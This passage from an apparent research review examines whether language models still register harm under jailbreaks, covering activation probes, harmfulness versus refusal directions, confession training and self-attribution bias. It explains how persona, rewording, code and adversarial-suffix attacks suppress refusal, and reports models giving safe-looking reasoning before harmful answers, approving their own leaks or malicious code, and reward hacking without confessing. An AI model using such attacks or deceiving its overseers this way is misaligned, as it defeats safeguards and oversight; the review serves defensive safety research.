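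The group then trained probes on the models' activations to predict whether the answer would be harmful. On one test set, other language models that read the trace scored between 66 and 88 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Probes that combined activations from across the prompt and trace scored between 82 and 97, even though their training data was existing safety data, not the models' own answers. The probes caught about 40% of the deceptive cases, in which the trace looked safe but the answer was harmful, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

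This shows that traces leave out information about the coming answer. That information may not be recognition of harm, since a signal that the model is about to write something harmful would help the probe just as much. The label "safe" also doesn't reliably show whether the model recognized harm. If the model calls the request dangerous in its trace and decides to refuse, the trace looks safe. If a harmful answer follows, the case counts as a mismatch between trace and answer, even though the model stated the risk plainly.

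A model can also spell out a harmful request in its trace without evaluating it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes attacks that scatter fragments of a request across a long document. The model may reassemble the request in its reasoning and carry it out without recognizing that it should refuse. A judge would count this as recognition if it searched the trace for dangerous content, but not if it looked for a verdict on that content.

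A model may state a risk out of habit, without having recognized one. Developers train some reasoning models on examples that check a request against a safety policy, and a model can learn to open with that check routinely. GPT-OSS-20B's 93% could reflect reliable recognition, a habit of mentioning policy, or some of each. Telling these apart would require testing the model on matched benign requests.

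A yes/no label hides further differences. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful steps in reasoning traces, distinguishes wondering about a user's intent from settling on a charitable answer and using it to justify complying. A model that asks in its trace whether the user might be a student has raised the possibility of harm without judging the request harmful. Qin and colleagues' judge, which was given a yes/no question, could label such a trace either way.

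Qin and colleagues tested whether traces rationalize answers after the fact. They hid the answers and had a judge predict from the trace alone whether the model would comply, and the judge was right 93.5% of the time. But a judge can predict compliance from a trace that ends with a plan for the villain's speech, whether or not an earlier remark about harm affected the answer. Yong and Bach provide better evidence of influence because they rewrote sentences in the trace and measured what followed. However, they tested the effect of the excuse, not of the sentence that recognized the harm. An excuse also doesn't always lead to compliance. After Yong and Bach added safety examples to the training of s1.1-7B, about 37% of its safe answers still followed a trace that contained an excuse.

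Traces are therefore most useful for estimating the minimum number of attacks a model recognizes. If statements of the harm appear far more often in its traces for harmful requests than for matched benign ones, the model recognizes at least as many attacks as have such statements, at some point before answering. For the other attacks, we can't tell from the traces whether the model recognized the harm.

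### Asking the character

Researchers can question a model during the conversation even when its reasoning traces aren't visible, but under a role-play attack the answer may come from the character the model is playing. Qin and colleagues took their characters from a benchmark whose instructions describe the model as an expert actor and require all its output to stay in the character's persona and tone. A model that follows these instructions while playing Voldemort will answer a question about harm as Voldemort would.

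A model's moral answers reliably change with the persona it plays. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times as each of 100 personas. A model's average answer varied across personas with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 1 point. Repeated answers from the same persona varied much less, by about 0.3 points in the least stable models and 0.01 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a setting that allowed little randomness. An experimenter who asks a character ten times whether a request is harmful can therefore expect ten similar answers, but their consistency doesn't show whether the model would agree outside the role.

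No fixed correction can remove the persona's effect either, because its direction varies between models. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) compared moral scores for everyday dilemmas with and without an assigned persona. GPT-4o scored higher without one, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B scored lower. These studies used questionnaires and personal conflicts, which leave more room for disagreement than a request for help with a crime. Their personas were also mostly milder than a character built for a jailbreak.

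An evil persona can reverse a model's internal ranking of harmful and harmless tasks. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. They then paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless task on the same topic and placed a completed answer to each in the conversation. With no persona, the probe scored the harmless task higher by 4.52 on average, but under the evil persona it scored the harmful task higher by 1.15. A comparable probe on a separate text-reading model, given the same conversations, scored the harmless tasks higher in both conditions.

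The probe measured preference, and only after a harmful answer was already in the context, so it can't show what the model detects while reading an attack. But a model can't prefer harmful tasks to harmless ones without distinguishing between them. The reversal therefore suggests that the model kept at least some of that distinction under the persona and changed which side it favoured. If the same holds under a jailbreak, a model playing a villain could cheerfully write "there is nothing wrong with this" while fully recognising the harm.

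Asking a factual question instead of a moral one can reduce this problem. A villain and an assistant would disagree about whether a plan is wrong, but both can truthfully say whether it would injure people or break the law. A model playing a villain can therefore answer the factual question without leaving its role, although it might still have the character lie.

The alternative is to tell the model to drop the role and answer as itself. The reply is then easier to interpret as a judgment of harm, but it is less clear that the model would make the same judgment under the full attack, because the instruction has cancelled part of the wrapper. Like the questions in the previous section, the instruction may also restore recognition that was missing. In-character and out-of-character answers thus tend to err in opposite directions. If the model calls the request harmful both in and out of character,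 and calls a matched benign request harmless both times, neither the character's values nor the end of the role-play is likely to explain the result. If it calls the request harmful only out of character, the experimenter can't tell whether the persona had kept the model from reporting its judgment or the new instruction created that judgment.

### Before the answer or after it

The experimenter must also choose when to ask the model for its verdict. The question can come after the attack but before the answer, as in the reply inversion task of Zhao and colleagues, so that the model has not yet begun to help. But the verdict then becomes part of the context for everything the model writes next. A model that has just called a request harmful may refuse it for that reason, so the experimenter has to observe the normal answer in a separate branch of the conversation.

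Asking the model about harm after it has answered doesn't change the answer, but it lets the model judge the harmful text, as in the reply check of Phute and colleagues. The model can condemn that text without having noticed the harm while writing it, which would make recognition look more common than it was.

A second bias works the other way. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of code and other actions. The models rated each action either in a fresh conversation, where it came from the user, or in a follow-up, where it appeared as something the model had just done. They tended to rate the same action as safer in the follow-up, especially when they had actually produced it. In one setting, a model was five times more likely in a follow-up to approve a code change that had been influenced by malicious instructions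 hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and at 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The leniency came from where the action appeared in the conversation. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the leniency.

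Khullar and colleagues studied code and computer use, and they asked their follow-up questions without a jailbreak persona in place. Their result still complicates any comparison between a fresh conversation and a question asked after a jailbreak. If a model calls an attack harmful in a fresh conversation but acceptable after the jailbreak, the wrapper may have kept it from recognizing the harm, but the model may also be judging the answer leniently because it has just given it. An experimenter could separate these explanations by placing the same harmful answer in the conversation as another model's work, which weakened or removed the bias in most of Khullar and colleagues' settings.

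OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train such leniency out of a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model produces a second output, a confession, when prompted by a system message. The confession contains a list of the instructions and policies the answer should have followed, an assessment of whether it did, and any doubts. During training, a separate model rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the answer's reward.

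On tests that provoked misbehaviour such as reward hacking and hallucination, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so if the model misbehaved in 20% of them, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. Almost all of these failures happened when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realized its mistake. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning trace, which suggests that they could also work for models whose reasoning is hidden or absent.

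If the same pattern held for jailbreaks, a missing confession would suggest that the model had not recognized the harm. That inference is weaker for models without confession training. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared confessions before and after training and found that the untrained model more often expressed uncertainty about whether it had misbehaved. They also separated confessions that counted the behaviour as a failure from those that only listed it as an uncertainty. This distinction would be useful for jailbreaks, where a model may acknowledge that its answer was dangerous but maintain that the fictional setting allowed it.

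Refusals to discuss an earlier answer need a separate category. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asks models whether their previous answer contained anything false or left out key facts, then scores each response as a confession, a denial or neither. If a jailbroken model gives a stock refusal when asked about harm, the refusal shows caution about the topic but doesn't reveal how the model judges its earlier answer.

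A model may draw on more than the visible text when it confesses. Barak and colleagues point out that it has the same weights as the model that answered and can use the activations from its earlier reasoning, including anything it never put into words. They don't yet know how much this helps, and they suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. For jailbreaks, the comparison would need models that are equally good at spotting harm in text. If a model reported no more accurately on its own jailbroken answers than on another model's, its admission that an answer was harmful would be a judgment made by rereading the answer.

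## Internal signs of harm recognition in single-message attacks

Reasoning traces and answers to questions capture only what a model puts into words. If the model's weights are public, a researcher can instead read harmfulness from its activations while it processes an attack, without adding anything to the conversation. She first fits a harmfulness direction *v* on ordinary prompts. She then sends the attack as a normal message, records the activation *h* at one layer and one token, and scores how closely it lines up with the direction:

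score = *h* · *v* / (|*h*| |*v*|)

If the attack scores about as high as plain harmful requests, the model seems to recognize the harm during the attack, whereas a score like a harmless request's suggests that it doesn't. The measurement doesn't change how the model runs during an attack. Interpreting the score is difficult because its meaning depends on how the researcher built *v* and which token *h* comes from.

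### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A chat model usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so a direction that separates those two groups could track either harm or refusal. To tell which, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused, all without any jailbreak. They then checked whether each of these mistakes resembled the refused harmful requests or the accepted harmless ones. They did this in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, both at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins.

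| Mistake | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Resembles refused harmful requests | Resembles accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Resembles accepted harmless requests | Resembles refused harmful requests |

Activations group by whether the request is harmful at the end of the request, but by what the model is about to do at the end of the template, even though the model has processed the whole request by both positions. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, and only activations at the last token of the request grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all the models. Measuring activations a few tokens later can therefore capture something other than harmfulness.

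They acknowledge that their interpretation could be wrong, because a model might accept a harmful request after misjudging it as harmless. The grouping at the end of the template could then still reflect how harmful the model thinks the request is. Comparing groups can't rule this out, so they also edited the activations and watched what the model did.

### The reply inversion task

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations of a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so this result doesn't show that the two directions represent different things.

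Zhao and colleagues used a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would lead to different answers. They put the request into a sentence about what the user wants and then asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Recognizing harm should therefore lead the model to give the agreeable-sounding "Certainly", while a push toward refusal should favour "No".

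| Request | No edit | Edit along the harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The result is convincing evidence that the harmfulness direction is not just a refusal direction, because adding it pushed the model away from "No". Adding a refusal direction would have made "No" more likely.

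Zhao and colleagues' task can't show whether the refusal direction affects the model's judgment of harm. With the direction added, the model still answered "No" when asked whether harmless requests could cause harm, and they take this as a sign that its judgment stayed the same. But if the direction promotes refusal, adding it would produce "No" whatever the model judged. The model also denied that harmful requests could cause harm when the direction was added, so the direction seems to promote words used in refusals.

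A later paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), found a similar separation in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model. It built a harm direction from pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests, again at the end of the request. The average scores of the two groups were about five standard deviations apart. The direction had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues report about 0.1. The GPT-OSS direction also overlapped little with the activations that the model uses for moral judgments. A high score may therefore reflect danger more than moral wrongness, which would fit a model that plays a villain and still detects the danger.

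*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested whether refusal depends on the harm signal. Erasing a harm direction at one layer substantially lowered refusal rates in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. This result would be expected if refusal depends on the harm signal, but erasing a refusal direction also lowers refusal rates. The experiment therefore needs a further test, such as reply inversion, to show which of the two it erased.

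The reply inversion task used only plain requests, so it shows that the direction tracks harm outside an attack. Using the direction inside an attack assumes that it still tracks harm there.

### Jailbreak prompts that seem to look harmless

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed large for some types of attack. Their conference slides extend this to jailbreak prompts in general, saying that models identify them as harmful and decide not to refuse. The paper limits the claim to certain jailbreak methods, which fits the results better.

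Even the limited version supports the earlier doubt about plots like Ding and colleagues', where jailbreak prompts shift toward the harmless group at the last token of the whole prompt. Plain harmful requests that the model accepts also cluster with harmless ones at that token, so the shift may only show that the model is about to comply.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) reports the broadest evidence that jailbreaks weaken recognition. Earlier work had found that the open model Vicuna still distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones under two types of jailbreak. Ball and her co-authors tested 26 types with 352 harmful requests on seven open models. They had ChatGPT rewrite each request into a harmless one that kept most of its words and structure, then used the mean difference in middle-layer activations between the harmful and harmless versions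 as their harmfulness direction. Pairing requests this way controls for wording better than comparing requests from unrelated data sets.

In a refused request without a jailbreak, the harmfulness score rose steeply toward the end of the prompt and tended to fall during the answer. Successful jailbreaks lowered the score at the end of the prompt in most of the models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

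A larger drop in the score did not mean a more successful attack. Two of the attack types with the largest drops hide the request among unrelated writing tasks. One of them, which asks for poems, succeeded only 33% of the time against Vicuna 13B and 30% against Qwen1.5 14B. An attack that casts the model as an evil confidant lowered Qwen's score less but succeeded 96% of the time.

A simpler explanation for the large drops is that the score might reflect only the most recent topic. In both writing-task attacks, harmless tasks follow the harmful request, so the score at the end of the prompt could be low even if the model had registered the harm. To find out whether it had, a researcher would have to measure at the end of the harmful request, wherever it appears in the prompt.

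The comparison with success rates is also limited because Ball and colleagues averaged the drop over successful attacks only. Their figures allow comparisons between attack types, but they don't show whether a given attack lowers the score more when it succeeds than when it fails, which is the comparison that would best link the drop to success.

#### Which signal did the score measure?

Where the activations are read matters even more. In the earlier version of their paper, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) say that their "last instruction token" corresponds to the tag that closes the instruction. That tag is part of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. The drop that Ball and colleagues attribute to harmfulness could therefore be a drop in refusal.

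They were aware of the risk because Arditi and colleagues had already linked these tags to refusal. As a check, they built a second harmfulness direction by averaging over every token of the instruction. It gave similar results, though the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. This is some evidence that harmfulness itself falls. However, a new direction doesn't help much if the measurement is still taken at the closing tag, because any overlap between that direction and refusal will still affect the result.

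Ball and colleagues also tested whether the drop matters for the attack. They computed the average change in activations that each type of jailbreak causes, and called this a jailbreak vector. Subtracting one type's vector during an attack of another type usually made the model refuse. They then removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors and repeated the test. The table shows the share of previously successful attacks that still worked, with a random vector for comparison.

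| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness part removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

Compared with the random vector, removing the harmfulness part reduced the vectors' effect by about 70% in Vicuna and Llama 2, about half in Qwen and almost nothing in MPT. So whatever this direction captures is central to many jailbreaks in four of the five models, but something else also contributes.

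If the direction captures refusal, though, the table may show only that restoring the model's tendency to refuse makes it refuse. Ball's group validated their direction by adding it to harmless questions and getting refusals, but Zhao's experiments show that a refusal direction passes that test as easily as a harm direction does. Reply inversion on the same direction would have been more informative.

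### Persona, rewording and code

Chua and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal signals under three types of attack, at the positions Zhao's group recommends. They built the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at the end of the template, each from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, DAN persona prompts suppressed only the refusal signal, PAIR, which rewords requests, suppressed the harmfulness signal, and CodeAttack, which disguises requests in code, suppressed both.

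The persona result is the best internal evidence so far that a model can recognize harm in a single-message attack and still comply. It was measured at the right token, and it held across layers 12 to 28, so it doesn't depend on choosing one particular layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the persona prompts also stayed close to plain harmful requests.

The result for reworded requests is harder to interpret. When these attacks succeeded on Llama, the refusal signal was active but the harmfulness signal was missing. The missing harmfulness signal fits Chua and colleagues' argument that attacks succeed by suppressing one of the two signals. But if the refusal direction tracks whether the model is about to refuse, it should not be active just before the model complies. At least one of the two directions may not measure what its name suggests on this type of attack.

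The reworded requests also scored lower on harmfulness than ordinary harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewording makes a request resemble educational or safety-minded text, which the model represents as even less harmful than everyday questions. The effect was strongest in the first few layers and the last few. The first layers have done little to combine the words of a request into an overall meaning, so a strong effect there more likely reflects vocabulary or sentence form than a judgment about harm.

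If a model doesn't register harm in a reworded request, it hasn't necessarily failed to recognize harm. A persona prompt usually contains the plain request word for word, but a reworded attack replaces it, sometimes with text that a reasonable reader would also consider harmless. A model that calls the plain request harmful in a fresh conversation has therefore judged a different text from the one in the attack.

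For the code attacks, both signals were close to those of harmless prompts in both models. This could mean that the models don't register the harm, or that a direction fitted on ordinary English doesn't pick up harm inside code. Chua and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and suggest including such attacks when fitting the directions. A direction fitted on harmful and harmless requests in the same code format would help to decide between the two explanations. If it reliably separated new examples, the information about harm was present and the original direction missed it.

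### Recognition while the answer is being written

A model that misses the harm in a request might still recognize it in its own answer. To look for this, Chua and colleagues built another pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of answers. They used benign answers to safe prompts, refusals of harmful prompts, and harmful answers to harmful prompts. Because the model normally refuses harmful prompts, they obtained the harmful answers by erasing the refusal direction while it wrote.

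If *B*, *R* and *H* are the average activations for benign, refused and harmful answers, the two directions are:

- answer-side harmfulness: *H* − *B*
- answer-side refusal: *R* − *H*

On successful persona and rewording attacks, the harmfulness and refusal signals were both strong once the model had begun to answer, even where the harmfulness signal had been missing at the prompt. On code attacks, the signals were weaker but still distinguished the answers from benign ones. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content while writing it, but that its refusal signal comes too late to change the course of the answer.

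#### A judgment or just harmful text?

*H* − *B* compares answers about crimes with answers about subjects such as Roman history. A language model has to represent explosives to write about them, so the direction might track a dangerous subject, or harmful wording, without any judgment that the answer is harmful.

The geometry of the two directions gives a partial reply. Chua and colleagues report a cosine between them, at layer 27, of 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 in Qwen2.5-7B. Both numbers are positive, and from the definitions above it follows that

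(*R* − *H*) · (*H* − *B*) > 0

The shift in activations from harmful answers to refusals continues in the same direction as the shift from benign answers to harmful ones, so refusals must score higher on average than harmful answers on the harmfulness direction. The direction must reflect something that refusals and harmful answers share, not just harmful text, because refusals contain few or no dangerous instructions. One candidate is the harmful request, which is still in the context and can affect the activations on the answer's tokens.

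The same inequality undermines the claim about late refusal, because it implies that harmful answers score higher than benign ones on the refusal direction even in a model with no tendency to stop. The effect should be especially large in Qwen, where the cosine is 0.69. A high refusal score during a jailbroken answer is therefore poor evidence that the model had begun to refuse.

The Qwen results also give reason to doubt that the signal that returns in the answer is the same one that was missing from the prompt. Qwen's harmfulness directions at the prompt and in the answer have a cosine of only 0.31 at layer 27, so they are related but mostly measure different things. For each type of prompt, Chua and colleagues plotted the answer at the token where that type's reading peaked, which will make recovery look stronger than it would at a typical token.

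Their training experiments provide a different test. If the harm in a code attack is visible only in the answer, then training a model to link harmfulness to refusal in the answer should protect it better than training the link at the prompt. The results matched this prediction in Llama but not in Qwen. In Llama, the harm score of replies to code attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22 after training on the answer side and 0.27 after training on the prompt side, compared with 0.39 after similar training with neither link. In Qwen, the score was 0.33 for the answer side and 0.27 for the prompt side.

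Researchers could also measure harmless answers on the same subjects, such as an account of how police dispose of bombs, to see whether the topic alone produces a high reading. Another comparison would be to give the model the same harmful text as a passage to summarize. If the reading is just as high for that passage, it reflects what the text contains and is little evidence of how the model judges its own answer. Chua and colleagues describe the answer-side directions as measuring properties of the answers.

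Even if the model does make a harm judgment, its timing matters. A signal that appears twenty tokens into an answer can help a monitor cut the answer off, but it doesn't show that the model recognized the harm when it agreed to help.

### Adversarial suffixes

No experiment is needed to show that an adversarial suffix leaves the model's harm judgment at the request's last token unchanged, because the suffix comes after that token.

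A carry-over rate measured at the last token of the request would be 100% for every suffix, including those that never fail, so it can't distinguish effective suffixes from ineffective ones. A measurement at the end of the user's message, which is now the end of the suffix, can come out either way. A finding that harm recognition "survives" a suffix therefore means little unless it specifies which of the two positions was measured. It is more useful to test whether the model's representation of harm at the request still influences the tokens that shape the answer.

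Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction, but did not establish whether they also remove the model's internal representation of harmfulness. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes lowered the harmfulness score, but they measured it at the end of the whole prompt, after the suffix, where the score may also reflect refusal.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced how a jailbreak suffix's effect travels through the model, working mainly with Gemma 2 2B and a widely used automated method for finding suffixes. Transformers move information between tokens through attention, so the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to selected later tokens and checked whether the attack still worked. The attack almost always failed when they blocked the route to the template tokens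 just before the answer, but only occasionally when they blocked other routes.

The suffix does more than supply a compliant opening, such as "Sure", for the model to continue from. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote such an opening into the answer themselves and blocked the same route. Even with that opening, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes.

They also measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to what the last template token receives through attention. With an ordinary suffix, the request contributed a substantial share. With a successful adversarial suffix, the request's share was close to zero from the early layers onward, and in some of the later layers almost all of the contribution came from the suffix. The adversarial suffix contributed more than one and a half times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreak instructions.

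The model has registered the harm on the tokens of the request, but very little information from them reaches the template tokens, where refusal would normally form. Neither of the two explanations of a successful attack quite fits this. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured where the information at the template comes from, not how strongly it signals harm, so the loss of the harm signal there is an inference. The inference is reasonable because information about the harm has to come from the request.

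The blocking experiment supports this, because the model went back to refusing once the suffix could no longer reach the template tokens. So the suffix had left the information needed for a refusal intact and only kept it from having an effect. A guard that reads harmfulness at the end of the actual request would be unaffected by the suffix, provided it could find where the request ends.

Handwritten jailbreaks don't crowd out the request as much, which suggests that they work differently. Yet Ball and colleagues found that the jailbreak vector from suffix attacks could stop successful attacks of every other type they tried in both Vicuna models and Qwen. These findings can both be true if attacks interfere with the model in different ways but leave it in a similar state just before it answers, which is about where the jailbreak vectors are taken from.

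### Where the studies conflict

The results on persona attacks appear to conflict. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal persists, while Ball and colleagues found that two persona prompts lower it, as the other successful attacks do. Measuring at different token positions could explain the conflict. If the score at the closing tag is largely a refusal score, both groups observed a loss of refusal, and only Chua's group measured harmfulness. The studies also used different persona prompts and models, so testing this explanation would require measuring the same prompts at both positions in one model.

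Findings still conflict on whether models recognize harm in reworded requests. Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness signal into a detector that labels a prompt harmful if the model's activation at the end of the request is closer to those for harmful prompts than to those for harmless ones. It labelled 75% of the persuasion attacks that had succeeded against Qwen2 as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. These attacks also reword the request, but most apparently left its harm recognizable. Chua and colleagues found the opposite in Llama for requests reworded by PAIR.

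Their results for Qwen2.5-7B might have shown whether the model family explains the difference, but they describe those results inconsistently. They say in one place that the reworded prompts score moderately to highly on both harmfulness and refusal, and in another that rewording makes the harmfulness score negative in both Llama and Qwen. Only the first description would be consistent with the results from Zhao's detector.

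The 75% figure is the closest these studies come to measuring how often a model recognizes harm in individual prompts during an attack. It suggests that Qwen2 registered the harm in about three-quarters of these successful attacks and not in the rest. A firm estimate would require the false-alarm rate for harmless requests presented just as persuasively. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between risk categories than the refusal direction does, so a detector built on an average across categories will miss some harms for reasons unrelated to the attack.

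Results like these may also depend on which pretraining run produced the model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 one-billion-parameter models from 25 datasets. They pretrained three models on each dataset, changing only the random seed, then made two safety-trained versions of each, again changing only the seed. They sent the models 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often each prompt avoided a refusal. These rates had a correlation of 0.98 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.81 between models from different runs on the same data.

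When the pretraining seed changed, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the same in only 27% of pairs. Chang and colleagues compared the models' behaviour, not their harmfulness signals, and the models are small. Still, if chance in pretraining determines which personas get past a model, it may also affect which ones leave the harmfulness signal intact. The three patterns in Llama-3.1-8B come from one training run, so they may not hold for persona, rewording and code attacks in general.

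A more basic objection to all these comparisons is that a wrapped prompt differs from a plain one in length, format, vocabulary and final token, as well as in whether the harm is visible. Any of these differences can move an activation along a direction that a researcher fitted on short, plain prompts. Ball and colleagues partly addressed this by translating the requests into Italian, which changes their form without getting past the model's refusals. The resulting vector resembled the jailbreak vectors much less than they resembled one another, so the similarity between jailbreaks isn't just an effect of changing the prompt. But translation doesn't add a persona, rules or extra length, so this test doesn't control for them.

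A long wrapper might lower the harm score even though the model registers the harm as clearly as before. A persona prompt full of talk about crime and broken rules might raise the score, making the model appear to recognize a harmful request when it was only responding to the wrapper. Chua and colleagues compared wrapped harmful requests with unwrapped harmless ones, so their persona result could have this second explanation. Testing harmless requests in the same persona wrapper would show whether it does.

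## Role-play prompts tested part by part, with edits to activations

Chowdhury and colleagues put harmless requests into the same role-play wrappers as harmful ones. Their study is the closest controlled comparison so far of the same request outside and inside an attack. It covers the open models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B.

The group used 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set and 400 from HarmBench, each paired with a matching benign request. They wrote four wrappers that present a request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. Each request appears both plain and wrapped, so each pair yields four prompts. GPT-5.1 labelled the replies as refusals, harmful help or neither.

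Depending on the model and test set, refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% for plain harmful requests, but only from 0% to 10.4% for wrapped ones. To compare successful attacks with failed ones, the group took the requests that a model had refused when plain and split them by whether the model still refused them in the wrapper ("refusal kept") or no longer did ("refusal lost").

### The same contrast inside and outside the wrapper

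Subtracting the benign prompt from the harmful one in the same wrapper removes whatever changes the wrapper causes in both. For a group of request pairs, at one layer and one place in the prompt, the two contrasts are:

*r* = (mean activation on plain harmful requests) − (mean activation on plain benign requests)

*d* = (mean activation on wrapped harmful requests) − (mean activation on wrapped benign requests)

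The score is the projection of the wrapped contrast onto the plain one:

score = (*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

A score of 1 means the plain contrast is present at full strength inside the wrapper, and a score of 0 means it is absent.

Suppose an activation has only two entries. The plain harmful requests average (5, 3) and the plain benign ones (1, 1), so *r* = (4, 2) and *r* · *r* = 20. In the wrapper, the harmful requests average (9, 4) and the benign ones (6, 2). Both averages are far from their plain values, but their difference, *d* = (3, 2), still gives a score of (12 + 4)/20 = 0.8. If *d* were (1, −1), the score would be (4 − 2)/20 = 0.1.

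Chowdhury and colleagues compute this score at two places, with a separate plain contrast for each. They call it "harmfulness retention" on the tokens of the request and "refusal transfer" on the template tokens between the user's message and the first word of the answer. These names include an interpretation of what the scores measure. Both scores compare harmful requests with benign ones and differ only in position, so the table below calls them the request score and the answer-start score. The values are averages over the last quarter of each model's layers.

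| Test set and model | Request score: refusal lost | Request score: refusal kept | Answer-start score: refusal lost | Answer-start score: refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Llama-3.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench, Gemma-2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| AdvBench, Qwen2.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench, Qwen3 | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |
| HarmBench, Llama-3.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
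| HarmBench, Gemma-2 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| HarmBench, Qwen3 | 0.88 | – | 0.09 | – |

The request score is about the same whether the attack succeeds or fails, but the answer-start score is clearly lower when it succeeds. (Qwen3 has no "refusal kept" group because every wrapper overturned every refusal.) The researchers conclude that role-play does not necessarily erase the recognition of harm but can weaken its connection to refusal, which they call the safety relay.

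Some of the "refusal kept" groups are tiny. For example, Llama kept refusing only five of its AdvBench requests under the military wrapper. The gap at the answer start persisted when the researchers dropped wrappers with few refusals, and when they used one plain contrast, computed from separate requests, for both groups. They also found a high request score and a low answer-start score in Llama-3.1-70B, and in the three smaller original models with program-generated role-play prompts.

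Information about harm may remain at the answer start even when the score there is low. In the example with a score of 0.1, the wrapped contrast is still about a third as long as the plain one but points in a different direction. In the real models on AdvBench, the wrapped contrast at the answer start was 17% to 29% as long as the plain one, and the cosine between the two was 0.29 to 0.53. A probe fitted inside the wrapper might still separate harmful requests from benign ones there.

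### Whether a high request score means recognition

The two requests in a pair use different words, and the request score comes from the tokens of those words. If the harmful request mentions a weapon and the benign one doesn't, their activations will differ in much the same way with or without a wrapper, even in a model that doesn't recognize harm. Averaging over hundreds of pairs cancels differences specific to one pair but not those that many pairs share, such as violent vocabulary. Researchers could check this by computing the score for two sets of benign requests, say about cooking and gardening. If that score were also near 0.8, the request score would be poor evidence that the model recognizes harm.

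The order of the prompt also guarantees part of the score. In these wrappers, the task, the rules and the cue that opens the answer all come after the request, so they can't affect the activations on the request's tokens. Only the persona and the scenario can lower the request score. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and say that comparing the two positions doesn't isolate a failure to pass information along.

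A group average also can't show how many requests the model recognized. Because the projection is linear, a group's score equals the average of its pairs' scores. A value of 0.8 could mean that every pair kept 80% of the contrast, or that 80% of the pairs kept all of it and the rest kept none. Carry-over would be quite different in the two cases. To estimate it, researchers would need each pair's score and a cutoff tested on benign requests.

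The drop at the answer start is partly to be expected. When the requests are plain, the model refuses the harmful one and usually answers the benign one, so the contrast at the answer start is largely between refusing and answering. If the model then answers both wrapped requests, that contrast has to shrink, whatever made the attack succeed. The scores also come from the last quarter of the layers, while edits to the activations affect refusal most in earlier layers, such as layers 10 to 12 of Llama's 32. The scores may therefore reflect an outcome that earlier layers have already determined.

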